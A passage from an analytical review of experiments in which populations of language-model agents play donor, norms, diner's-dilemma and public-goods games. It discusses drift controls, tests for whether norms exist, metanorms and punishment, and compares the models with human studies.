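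The neutral condition keeps the rewriting but has no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the program discards two agents at random and replaces them with rewritten copies of others, also chosen at random. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, using the same sets of problems, with these average results:

| | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
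|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Neither change in the neutral condition was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Pilgrim and colleagues compared the markets with the neutral condition in the final round and attribute three of the four market changes to selection: the rise in accuracy in the accuracy market, and the falls in accuracy and token use in the token market. They do not attribute the rise in token use in the accuracy market to selection, because the final-round token counts in that market and the neutral condition (443 and 383) were not reliably different.

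Drift may have occurred in the neutral condition even though the change there was not significant. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points (*p* = 0.039 before correction), half as much as in the accuracy market, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out some mutation bias. The neutral populations also replaced agents nearly three times as fast as those in the accuracy market. This gave rewriting more opportunity to change them, so the comparison may overstate drift in the accuracy market. Still, without the neutral condition, one would probably have credited the market with the whole rise.

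The token market is the clearer case because selection worked against the drift. Rewriting alone raised accuracy to 67 per cent, while the token market lowered it to 10 per cent. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though there was no penalty for wrong answers. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and get more answers right, so a market that removes agents with high token use also removes the more accurate ones. Selection on earnings in a donor game could likewise change generosity as a side effect of favoring some other trait.

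This experiment is about arithmetic rather than cooperation. No agent's answer affects another's balance, whereas the value of a donor-game strategy depends on what everybody else does. The experiment also used a much newer Claude model than Vallinder and Hughes did. It shows that drift can be large enough to matter and provides a way to measure it, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in donations was due to drift.

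### The control a donor game would need

The matching control would keep the game and the prompts but choose the six surviving agents at random. If donations rose as steeply as before, the rise would not depend on the richer half surviving. Ten such runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost roughly $100.

Random survival would not remove all selection, because newcomers see the survivors' strategies next to their final scores and can still follow the highest-scoring one. A full control would also shuffle the scores. Comparing random-survival runs with true and shuffled scores would show how much of the selection comes from newcomers' choices. The prompt should still tell agents that the best-performing half survives, even though this would no longer be true, because removing that sentence might change how they play.

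Donors react to what others gave, so a newcomer may give more than the survivors did simply because the agents around it are more generous. Vallinder and Hughes therefore propose comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. If every newcomer and survivor played the same eleven opponents, differences in what they gave would come from their own strategies.

Experimenters can also change the selection rule while keeping the rewriting the same. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment of this kind by Celiktemel and others, including Vallinder and Hughes. Prompts collapsed into defection when individuals competed but stayed prosocial under selection between groups. If the rewriting was the same in both cases, mutation bias cannot explain the difference, though it may have contributed to either outcome.

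### Three tests for a norm

Even if selection spread a behaviour, the agents' treatment of one another may not be what sustains it. Anagnou and Salge define a norm as a regularity in a community's behaviour that its members maintain socially, and they require that different communities in similar conditions be able to settle on different regularities. For social maintenance, agents must be able to affect one another, and they must have a stake (something they act as if they care about) that others can improve or damage. The definition assumes nothing about what goes on inside the agents.

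This definition of a norm excludes two kinds of conformity. Animals that all drink at the same water source in a dry landscape are not following a norm, because the landscape explains their behaviour. High-frequency trading firms pressure one another to become faster, but this is not a norm either, because firms in every such market push towards the limit of current technology and no market settles on a slower speed. Anagnou and Salge call the second kind social scaffolding.

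They turn the definition into three tests. They describe Vallinder and Hughes's experiment but do not run the tests on it, so we can only infer what the tests would involve there.

They test for a regularity by checking whether variation in some trait shrinks across the population. In the donor game, the natural trait is the share an agent gives. A rising average is not enough, because a population that averages 70 per cent could consist of agents who all give 70, or half who give everything and half who give 40. Vallinder and Hughes chart each agent's average donation in the best run of each model, so someone could already apply this test to those runs. The test is easy to pass. Copies of the same model that read the same strategies will probably become more alike anyway, and a population in which everyone gives 5 per cent also passes.

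To test whether a regularity is socially maintained, an experimenter can remove the means by which agents affect each other's stakes and see whether the regularity disappears. Donors reward and punish mainly by adjusting their gifts to the recipient's record. Hiding the record would prevent this, but it would also leave Claude's late strategies without the numbers their formulas need. Showing each donor the record of a randomly chosen agent instead of the recipient's would be cleaner, because the formulas would still work but generosity would no longer affect what an agent receives. Agents that did not know about the swap would have no reason to change their behaviour, so the experimenter would have to announce it or let the population evolve for several more generations. A collapse in giving would then suggest that the agents' reactions had been sustaining it. Vallinder and Hughes's shortened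 trace does not replace this test, because donors still saw the recipient's own last donation.

If giving survived the swap, it might still be a norm. People often keep to a norm after others stop enforcing it, and Anagnou and Salge count such behaviour as a norm if the same community maintained it earlier. If the community never did, the behaviour may be explained by the environment, or it may be what they call an emulated regularity, which a model reproduces from human text. Their example is an experiment by Zhu and others in which a model often gave up a correct answer after reading that all the other participants had chosen the same wrong one. Those participants existed only as text in the prompt and could not react to the model. For the donor game, one could run populations with random survival, shuffled scores and swapped records from the first generation on. Agents in these populations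 would never gain an advantage from generosity, so if donations still rose, the most likely cause would be a bias in the model.

The remaining test is to repeat the experiment many times and see whether populations settle on different values. Donations took off in only three of the five Claude runs, but this difference is not conclusive. Chance would scatter the runs even if all of them were drifting towards the same value, and ten generations may be too few to distinguish a population that has settled at a low level from one that is slow to rise. Longer runs would help because slow populations would catch up. The five GPT-4o populations all declined, so on this evidence their low donations fail the test. The difference between Claude and GPT-4o does not count as a pass either, since populations built on different models are not in similar conditions.

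Population size can also affect whether a regularity looks like a norm or a bias. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which agents score points by choosing the same word as their partner. As Anagnou and Salge describe the results, small populations may settle on either word, but above a certain size all that reach agreement settle on the same one. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words. A regularity that looks like a norm among twelve donors might therefore look like a bias among a thousand. Flint and colleagues also found that interaction can create a bias that single agents lack, or override one that they have, so testing agents one at a time would not reveal a population's bias.

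Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, argue against identifying norms from behaviour alone. High contributions may come from imitation, strategy or a shared sense of what is right, so they also ask agents privately what others typically contribute and what would be socially acceptable. In their public goods game, run with four small models, the agents' answers became more alike over 20 rounds. In three of the four models, an agent that had contributed less than the amount it called acceptable tended to contribute more in the next round. But the program put each agent's answers into its later prompts, and asking the questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units out of 10. Anagnou and Salge prefer to rely on actions, because an agent can apologise and promise to improve without changing what it does.

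### Supplied and inherited stakes

Anagnou and Salge also distinguish stakes by their source. A supplied stake, like the instruction to maximise one's units, is in the prompt and disappears with it. An inherited stake comes from training, so the model has it in every task. They object that Vallinder and Hughes supplied the goal. Anagnou and Salge accept that experimenters also tell human volunteers what they can earn, but answer that we know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory and very little about what language models care about.

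A model's departures from what the payoffs favour can be as informative as people's. Fehr and Gächter could study anger because volunteers paid to fine others when the payoffs gave them no selfish reason to. In Huynh and colleagues' game, six players with 40 units each can contribute towards a target of 120 to avert a disaster that may destroy their savings. When the risk is zero, contributing costs the player and helps nobody. Yet with a neutrally worded prompt that stated no goal, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B each contributed 18 to 20 units on average, and Grok 4.20 contributed almost all of its units. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed almost nothing.

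Huynh and colleagues then told the models that only their own payoff mattered. Claude's contribution fell to 0.3 units, Gemini's to 1.4 and Qwen's to about 5, while Grok still contributed 37. So most of these models contribute by default, but a supplied goal can largely override that default. The default may not reflect a stake in the outcome, since an equal split of the target is also the most obvious answer to the prompt. Running the donor game with and without the instruction to maximise units would show how much of each model's behaviour depends on that goal.

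A model may also recognise the experiment and reproduce the published result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations, asked six frontier models to infer each simulation's aim from its instructions. They were right in 65 per cent of cases overall and in about 91 per cent for public goods and common-pool resource games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to an experiment in which agents converged on shared names. The experimenters answered in a *Reply* (2025) that contamination of the training data could not by itself explain the dynamics they observed. In a donor game, the neutral condition would help here too, because a model that has learned from published studies that cooperation should grow can make it grow whichever agents survive.

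## Societies that punish those who fail to punish

In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game with fines, agents lost nothing by leaving the fining to others. Under a metanorm, they would have expected to be fined for this. Axelrod modelled this idea in 1986, as did Boyd and Richerson in 1992. Two research groups have since adapted these models for language-model agents.

### Axelrod's norms game

Axelrod (1986) simulated players with limited rationality in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* and let the more successful strategies spread. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his simulation in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and described its rules in detail.

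Each of 20 agents in turn gets an opportunity to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the 19 others loses 1. If everybody defects and nobody punishes, each agent ends the round with 3 − 19 = −16 points, compared with 0 if nobody defects. Every opportunity has a known chance *S*, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given agent will see the defection. An agent that sees it can give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector.

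Agents have two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each with eight levels from 0 to 1. An agent defects if its boldness is higher than *S*. Its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. Suppose *S* is one half and everyone's vengefulness is 2/7. An agent with a boldness of 5/7 will defect and can expect about 2.7 fines (19 × ½ × 2/7). It loses 24 points from these fines, far more than the 3 it gained by defecting.

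Deterrence is therefore easy as long as somebody is willing to punish. But punishers lose 2 points for each fine they impose, while more forgiving agents keep theirs. After every four rounds, agents well above the average score leave two offspring, those well below it leave none, and the rest leave one, with occasional random changes to the traits. Vengefulness tends to decline, and bolder agents then score higher. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations.

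The metanorms game also lets agents punish those who fail to punish. When an agent sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the 18 remaining agents notices, again with probability *S*, and can give up 2 points to take 9 from the agent that did not punish. If *S* is one half and everyone else is fully vengeful, that agent saves 2 points by not punishing and loses 18 × ½ × 9 = 81 on average.

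The norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs of this game, and he argued that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo found the same after 100 generations. But when they let the simulation continue, the norm usually collapsed, because once hardly anyone defects, vengefulness makes no difference to an agent's score and drifts at random. If vengefulness happens to be low when defections reappear, they go largely unpunished and boldness spreads again.

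This explains the odd result that the norm held in almost all runs when Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10. Agents then defected often enough for forgiving ones to get caught. The norm collapsed quickly when they divided both the fine for failing to punish and the cost of imposing it by ten. They consider these lower values more realistic, since people may grumble at a latecomer but seldom at colleagues who didn't complain. The norm also collapsed quickly when they chose parents through contests between random pairs of agents.

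Axelrod also used the same vengefulness trait for both kinds of punishment, so an agent could not punish defectors while sparing those who failed to punish them. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link. The model shows that a metanorm can work, but only if agents are already disposed to enforce it.

### Why punishment can support almost any rule

*Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) presents two models, which Krasnow, Delton and colleagues summarise in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015). In the first, punishers fine free-riders, who then start to cooperate. If the punisher's own share of the resulting benefit exceeds the cost of imposing the fines, the population settles into a mixture of punishers, second-order free-riders and free-riders. Punishers do well only while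 they are rare, and Henrich and Boyd (2001) conclude that this kind of punishment cannot exceed a modest frequency.

In the second model, punishers also fine those who fail to punish. A simplified version shows why this can keep "anything else" in place too. Take a group of *n* members who all obey some rule, fine anyone who breaks it, and fine anyone who fails to fine. Obeying costs *c*, imposing a fine costs *k*, and each fine takes *p* from its target. A member who breaks the rule saves *c* and loses (*n* − 1) × *p*. A member who obeys but lets a violation pass saves *k* and also loses (*n* − 1) × *p*. So everyone does best to obey and to punish as long as

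(*n* − 1) × *p* > *c* and (*n* − 1) × *p* > *k*.

Neither condition requires the rule to benefit the group. Suppose a group of four has a rule to burn 5 tokens every round, and each fine takes 3 tokens from the person punished and costs the punisher 1. Anyone who keeps the 5 tokens loses 9 in fines from the other three, so nobody can profit by breaking the rule alone, even though nobody gains from it.

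A rule like this is hard to start because the first enforcer has to pay to fine everyone else in the group. According to Anagnou and Salge, which behaviour becomes established depends on historical happenstance, so different groups end up enforcing different customs.

Krasnow and colleagues doubt that the second model's assumption about fining non-punishers holds for real people, and they think theorists dismissed the first model too early. In their own simulations, agents punished only some of the time, and free-riders later cooperated when those who had punished them were present. Cooperation evolved without any metanorm, even in sizeable groups. A population of language-model agents that punishes free-riders and cooperates may therefore also lack a metanorm.

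### GPT-4 agents that cheat on a test

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) turns Axelrod's game into a test followed by a conversation. Seven agents, all running on a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, first choose between two commands. The test command gives a random score of about 50 points, and the cheat command gives about 30 more. The program then announces the scores and who cheated. In the discussion that follows, the agents speak one at a time. A speaker can name the next speaker, or give up 20 points to punish a named agent, who loses 90.

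The gain from cheating, the fine and the punisher's loss are ten times those in Axelrod's game, but here cheating harms nobody. Seven honest agents earn about 350 points in total and seven cheats about 560, while each fine removes 110 from the total. The game is therefore not a social dilemma, and in terms of points a ban on cheating is the kind of harmful rule that Boyd and Richerson describe. The payoffs give the agents no reason to oppose cheating, but GPT-4 presumably reproduces people's disapproval of cheating in exams.

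In the first experiment, each agent's prompt rated its boldness and vengefulness out of seven and described both traits. Horiguchi and colleagues compared groups with low values (1 to 3) and high values (5 to 7), allowed up to 21 turns of discussion and repeated each set-up ten times. Agents punished most when both traits were high and little when either was low. This shows that GPT-4 can act out a described temperament, but because the prompt specified how vengeful each agent was, the result is little evidence of how willing the model is to punish without such a prompt.

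The ten runs with bold and vengeful agents had very different outcomes. In two, the agents kept each other in check and nobody punished. In two others, an honest agent punished a cheat, and another cheat retaliated against the punisher. Judging by what the agents wrote, they were protecting those who used the same strategy as themselves. In another two, almost everyone cheated, and the others punished those who punished cheating, judging that they had disrupted order.

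Horiguchi and colleagues call this a type of metanorm. They go further in their abstract, reporting that agents formed norms for punishing those who do not punish cheating, and Anagnou and Salge repeat this finding. But in the runs described in the paper, the agents who got into trouble were those who *did* punish, which is nearly the reverse. Under Axelrod's metanorm, an agent that did not cheat would still be punished for failing to punish a cheater, and the paper includes no such case. The raw data are public, so anyone could count how often this happened.

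The two runs fit Boyd and Richerson's "anything else" better. A group in which nearly everyone cheats and punishes objectors is enforcing a norm of cheating, and in this game that norm even makes the group richer. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports the opposite result in humans. A simpler explanation for the agents' behaviour, though, is that their prompts made them bold enough to cheat and vengeful enough to hit back. In one of the two runs everyone punished everyone else, which looks more like a feud than the defence of a rule.

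A second experiment let the traits evolve over 40 generations. The two agents with the most points left two copies each, the middle three left one each, and the bottom two left none. The program then changed one trait of one random agent to a random value. The traits converged, and their averages circled around the middle of the scale. The number of punishments rose at first and then stabilized. Horiguchi and colleagues conclude that a balance of the two traits is crucial for survival.

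The random changes alone could have produced much of this. Seven agents have 14 trait values in total, and one is redrawn each generation. If the new values are drawn evenly from the whole scale, then after 40 generations only (13/14)⁴⁰, or about 5 per cent, of any initial distance from the middle of the scale would remain on average, even if points had no influence on who survived. Traits also become more alike in a population of seven whenever some agents leave two copies and others none. As in the donor game, runs with random survival would be needed to show what selection contributed.

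The third experiment is the most interesting because it described agents in words instead of numbers. GPT-4 made up personalities of about ten words, then rephrased those of successful agents before the program passed them on. In one of five trials, many agents kept cheating throughout the 40 generations. In two others, cheats soon disappeared. Agents punished more in trials and generations with more cheating, although nobody had assigned them a level of vengefulness. This is better evidence than the first experiment that GPT-4 agents will give up some of their own payoff to punish cheats, though some of the invented personalities may have been punitive.

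The different outcomes are also encouraging under Anagnou and Salge's test of whether similar populations can settle on different behaviour. But Horiguchi and colleagues say the outcome depends on the initial pool of personalities, which varied, and five trials are too few to separate the pool's effect from the effect of how the agents treated one another. The rephrasing may also have changed the personalities.

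### A shared restaurant bill

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, built a closer counterpart to Boyd and Richerson's models. Eight agents running on Meta's Llama 3 70B eat out in two groups of four and split the bill equally within each group. Each agent orders either a budget meal or a more expensive premium meal, which it prefers. In this diner's dilemma, an agent who orders the premium meal enjoys all of it but pays only a quarter of the extra cost. After the meal, agents can scold one another, which lowers the scolder's payoff by *k* and the target's by *p*.

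Each agent's prompt contains one of four strategies:

| Strategy | What it orders | Whom it scolds |
|---|---|---|
| Moralist | Budget | Those who order premium, and those who fail to scold |
| Cooperator-punisher | Budget | Those who order premium |
| Easy-going cooperator | Budget | Nobody |
| Reluctant cooperator | Premium until someone scolds it, then budget | Nobody |

Moralists also scold agents who fail to scold a non-scolder. If an easy-going cooperator doesn't scold another agent for a premium meal, and a cooperator-punisher doesn't scold the easy-going cooperator, moralists scold them both.

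After each meal, the program compares an agent A with a randomly chosen role model B from either group. A adopts B's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi rule,

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (payoff of B − payoff of A))),

where β determines how sensitive agents are to differences in payoff. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues set it to 1. If A and B have earned the same, the probability is 50 per cent. The further B is ahead, the closer it gets to 100, but A sometimes copies a role model who has done worse.

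For example, suppose the premium meal is worth 2 units more to the person who eats it, and ignore the bill, which is the same for everyone in a group. If nobody scolds, a reluctant cooperator finishes 2 units ahead of an easy-going one. If the two are compared, the easy-going cooperator has an 88 per cent chance of copying the reluctant one. If one cooperator-punisher scolds the reluctant cooperator at a ratio of 3 to 1, the reluctant cooperator loses 3 units and the punisher loses 1. Both finish on −1, and either would have a 50 per cent chance of copying the other. At 6 to 1, the reluctant cooperator falls to −4 while the punisher stays at −1. The reluctant cooperator then has a 95 per cent chance of copying the punisher, who has only a 5 per cent chance of copying the reluctant cooperator.

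As in the public goods game, a fine large enough to correct its target's behavior may be too small to help the punisher's strategy spread by imitation.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tried two starting mixes, each with three settings for the cost of scolding. They ran each combination once, for ten meals:

| Starting mix | *p* and *k* not specified | *p* = 3, *k* = 1 | *p* = 6, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
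| 3 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going, 2 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators take over by the second meal | Moralists and cooperator-punishers coexist | Moralists take over quickly |
| 2 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going, 3 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators dominate | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers alternate |

The reluctant cooperators lost in all four simulations with stated punishment costs and won in the two without. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues attribute those wins to the model choosing costs too low to deter anyone. If stating the costs made no difference, both wins would fall in the simulations without stated costs one time in 15. The pattern is also what one would expect from the Fermi rule, so it is probably real. It suggests that how far a strategy spreads depends heavily on who sets the punishment costs.

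The simulations provide no evidence that punishing non-punishers is better than punishing defectors alone. Moralists won outright against cooperator-punishers at the higher ratio with one starting mix and at the lower ratio with the other, but chance decides the winner once only these two strategies remain. Everyone then orders the budget meal, nobody has reason to scold, and both strategies earn the same. Each agent has an even chance of copying a role model of the other type, so the shares change at random until one strategy takes over.

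The simulations also don't test whether a society of moralists would last. The imitation rule can only spread strategies that are already present, so reluctant cooperators can't reappear once the last one has switched. Galan and Izquierdo's metanorm usually failed because new defectors appeared after vengefulness had drifted downwards, and this failure often took far more than ten generations. Longer simulations that occasionally assigned an agent a random strategy would allow for such a failure. They would have been slow at the time, since ten meals took about two and a half hours.

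Llama itself had little influence on the outcome. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that agents chose the meal their strategy called for in 100 per cent of cases and that their punishment decisions were highly reliable. Backgrounds such as a fondness for morning runs made no difference. A short program with the four strategies written as ordinary rules should therefore produce much the same dynamics. The high accuracy, which took considerable work on the prompts, is useful to know about for anyone simulating strategies described in plain language. But it also means that moralists scolded because they were prompted to, and the Fermi rule determined whether other agents adopted their strategy. The experiment tests whether punishment spreads once some agents practise it. Testing whether Llama would choose costly punishment of its own accord would require a prompt that states the costs and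 offers the option to scold but omits the strategies.

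## Choosing whether to join a group that can punish

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter decided whether players could punish one another. Outside the laboratory, people can often leave a group whose rules they dislike, or never join it. A group with fines might then lose both the free-riders who expect to pay them and the contributors who would rather not punish others. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006, *Science*) tested this in an experiment with people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted their experiment for language-model agents.

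### How people came to prefer the punishing group

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) gives a full account of the human experiment. The participants were 84 students in Erfurt, Germany, divided into seven populations of 12. At the start of each of 30 rounds, each participant joined either a group whose members could punish and reward each other or a group without sanctions. Participants then received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put in their group's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

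After that, everyone received another 20 tokens. Members of the punishing group could spend these on one another. A punishment token cost the giver 1 and took 3 from the recipient, while a reward token cost the giver 1 and added 1 to the recipient. Members of the other group kept their 20. In a group of any size, each member earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes.

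Only 37 per cent chose the punishing group in the first round. They contributed more than the others (12.7 tokens against 7.3) but earned less (38.1 against 44.4) because they spent so much on punishment. Free-riders, whom Gürerk defines as those contributing 5 tokens or less, earned 30.2 in the punishing group and 49.7 in the group without sanctions. Anyone who copied the highest earners would then have free-ridden in the group without sanctions, and more people did so in round 2.

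Free-riding in the group without punishment soon stopped being profitable, because fewer and fewer contributors were left to exploit. From round 5 onward, people who contributed at least 15 tokens in the punishing group earned more than free-riders in the other group. By the last round, 93 per cent of people were in the punishing group, where they contributed 19.4 tokens on average. The few who remained in the other group contributed nothing.

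A small minority sustained the punishing group through its costly early rounds. About 13 per cent of all participants joined it in round 1, contributed at least 15 tokens and punished others. Of those who switched to the group later, 63 per cent punished somebody as soon as they joined, which Gürerk attributes to a tendency to conform. Second-order free-riders earned more than punishers, but by less than 2 per cent towards the end, because hardly anyone still needed punishing.

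Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of participants were in the punishing group at the end, and in both Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn reliably more than the others. The early reluctance to join mostly did not recur, since between 53 and 69 per cent chose the punishing group in round 1. Final contributions in that group ranged from 10.7 tokens in Valencia to 19.8 in Zurich, so the Erfurt students are a demanding benchmark for language models.

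The result also depends on which other groups people can join. *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* describes an experiment with more kinds of group to choose from. Participants rejected plain peer punishment in favour of groups that could first agree on a norm or elect a judge to do the punishing.

### The same choice for seven copies of a model

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept most of the rules but used seven agents, all running on the same model, and 15 rounds. Before each decision, an agent sees its own choices, reasons and earnings from the previous five rounds, along with an anonymous record of what everyone did. The program reshuffles the labels each round, so agents cannot repay a particular individual. The prompts follow the instructions to the Erfurt students closely but do not tell agents what to aim for. An agent's payoff for a round is

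payoff = 20 − *c* + 1.6 × *C* / *n* + 20 − *s* + *r* − 3*p*

where *c* is its contribution, *C* is the total contributed in its group, *n* is the number of members, *s* is what it spends on rewarding and punishing, and *r* and *p* are the reward and punishment tokens it receives.

Suppose that all seven agents are in the punishing group, six contribute 20 tokens and one contributes nothing. The pool of 120 becomes 192, which gives each agent 27.4. Contributors finish with 47.4 tokens and the free-rider with 67.4, which is 15.4 more than the 52 it would have earned by contributing. If each contributor spends one punishment token on the free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 and finishes with 49.4, so it would have done better to contribute. The punishers still finish behind it, with 46.4 each, as in the earlier four-player example. If each spent a second token, they would finish ahead, with 45.4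 each against the free-rider's 31.4.

Members of both groups evidently received a second 20 tokens each round, as in Erfurt, although the main text of the paper mentions these tokens only for the punishing group. If only that group had received them, agents would have had little to decide, because joining it would have brought in 20 extra tokens a round. But a sample of the record that agents see includes a second-stage payoff of 20 for a member of the group without sanctions, and one o1-preview agent noted that free-riders in that group consistently earned 40. Agents running on o1-mini also averaged almost 40 tokens while spending 72 per cent of their rounds in the group without sanctions, which would have been impossible with a single endowment and such low contributions.

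### Contributions and membership by model

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the game between January and March 2025 with four conventional models and three reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. They tested one of the reasoning models, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. Newer models have since replaced all seven. The results are averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, which they ran only once because of the cost.

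| | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the punishing group | Contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.57 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
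| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.24 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare these contributions with the average of 18.3 tokens that people contributed in Erfurt, which only Llama exceeds. But the human average covers only members of the punishing group, while the models' averages cover all agents in both groups. The human game was also twice as long, and people contributed more as it went on.

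A later experiment by Gürerk, in which the alternative group could punish but not reward, allows a fairer comparison. There, too, members of the punishing group averaged 18.7 tokens over 30 rounds, but all participants together averaged only 10.9 over the first 15. All four conventional models, and o3-mini at medium and high effort, contributed more than that overall human average. Only o1-mini and, to a lesser degree, o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort fell clearly short of it.

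Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o agents chose the punishing group almost every time and showed none of the Erfurt students' initial reluctance. Prior information about the outcome could explain this. Gürerk found that people joined a punishing group more readily, and wasted less on punishment, when he first told them how earlier participants had fared. If a model's training data include the published experiment, they may influence its choices in the same way, especially since the prompt reuses much of the original wording.

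Joining the punishing group did not guarantee high contributions. Agents running on o3-mini at medium effort joined it every time but gave little more than half of their tokens.

### Four patterns of behaviour

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models by how contributions changed over the 15 rounds, and class all four conventional models as "increasingly cooperative". One Llama agent contributed 10 tokens in round 1 and 18 in round 3, citing the rising contributions around it. By round 6 it was contributing all 20, on the grounds that this would increase the pool and its own payoff and might influence how others rewarded and punished.

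The paper describes o1-mini as "increasingly defecting", and the written reasons of one of its agents show how this could start. In round 1, the agent joined the punishing group to encourage others and contributed 10 tokens, half of what it could have given. It had at least 30 tokens left before sanctions, but the others punished it so heavily that it finished the round with about −11. In round 2, it moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing, and by round 6 it was citing that first loss as a reason to stay there. Its free-riding followed a bad experience with punishment, as well as a calculation. The Erfurt students also lost tokens to punishment at first, but enough of them stayed to make the punishing group profitable.

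At low and medium effort, o3-mini showed "no change". One medium-effort agent contributed 10 tokens in all 15 rounds and never rewarded or punished anyone. It reasoned at first that 10 was a sensible compromise when it knew nothing about the others, and later that everybody gave 10. Seven copies of a model are likely to settle on the same compromise, and each then takes the others' matching contributions as evidence of a norm. The prompt strengthens this by repeating the agent's earlier reasons. Nobody in such a group finds out that if all of them contributed 20, each would earn 52 tokens instead of 46.

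The two "unstable" models, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, had contributions that swung up and down. They were also the only two models with a single run. Averaging five runs smooths out swings that happen at different times, so the number of runs may explain part of the contrast with the other models.

One o1-preview agent left the punishing group in round 4 for a safe 40 tokens a round, returned in round 8, and earned 66 in round 9 after others had given it 19 reward tokens. In round 14, it correctly worked out that it should contribute everything even if it were the only member, since the multiplier would turn its 20 tokens into 32. A lone member therefore faces no dilemma. The rules in Erfurt had removed this incentive by paying a lone member a flat 40 tokens.

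### Rewards in place of punishment

People in the Erfurt experiment assigned 1.66 punishment tokens for each reward token. All the models rewarded more than they punished, and the most cooperative ones punished very little. Llama agents assigned about 17 reward tokens for each punishment token, and GPT-4o agents hardly punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether models that behave like this understand deterrence.

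The agents may also have had few free-riders to punish. No agent running on a conventional model ever contributed 5 tokens or less, whereas 16 per cent of the Erfurt students who joined the punishing group in round 1 did. Adding a scripted free-rider to a group of Llama agents would show whether they punish when they have a reason to.

The rewards also probably did little to keep contributions up. If each of seven agents gives 3 reward tokens to each of the other six, everyone spends 18 and receives 18, so nobody is better off. One Llama agent described nearly this policy, rewarding all agents equally for their consistent contributions. Rewards create an incentive only if agents withhold them from those who contribute little. In the example above, a free-rider who missed out on 3 tokens from each of the others would lose 18, more than the 15.4 it gained. Withholding a reward also saves the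 giver a token, much as a donor in the donor game saves units by refusing to give. But rewards are hard to sustain, because an agent that stops giving them still receives them from others as long as they depend only on contributions.

Rewards alone did not sustain cooperation among people. In another of Gürerk's experiments, participants chose between a group that could only reward and a group without sanctions. A reward token was worth more here, since the maximum payoff of 92 tokens implies that it added 3 to the recipient's account. Three quarters of participants joined the rewarding group straight away. Contributions there fell from an average of 11.5 tokens over the first 15 rounds to 8.6 over the last 15, and ended at 7.0. In the group that could only punish, contributions rose from 13.2 in the first round to 20 in the last. Most rewards went from one high contributor to another, and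 people who received them tended to contribute less in the next round.

The payoffs allow a rough estimate of how much the models punished. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. The average payoff should therefore be

40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × punishment tokens per agent.

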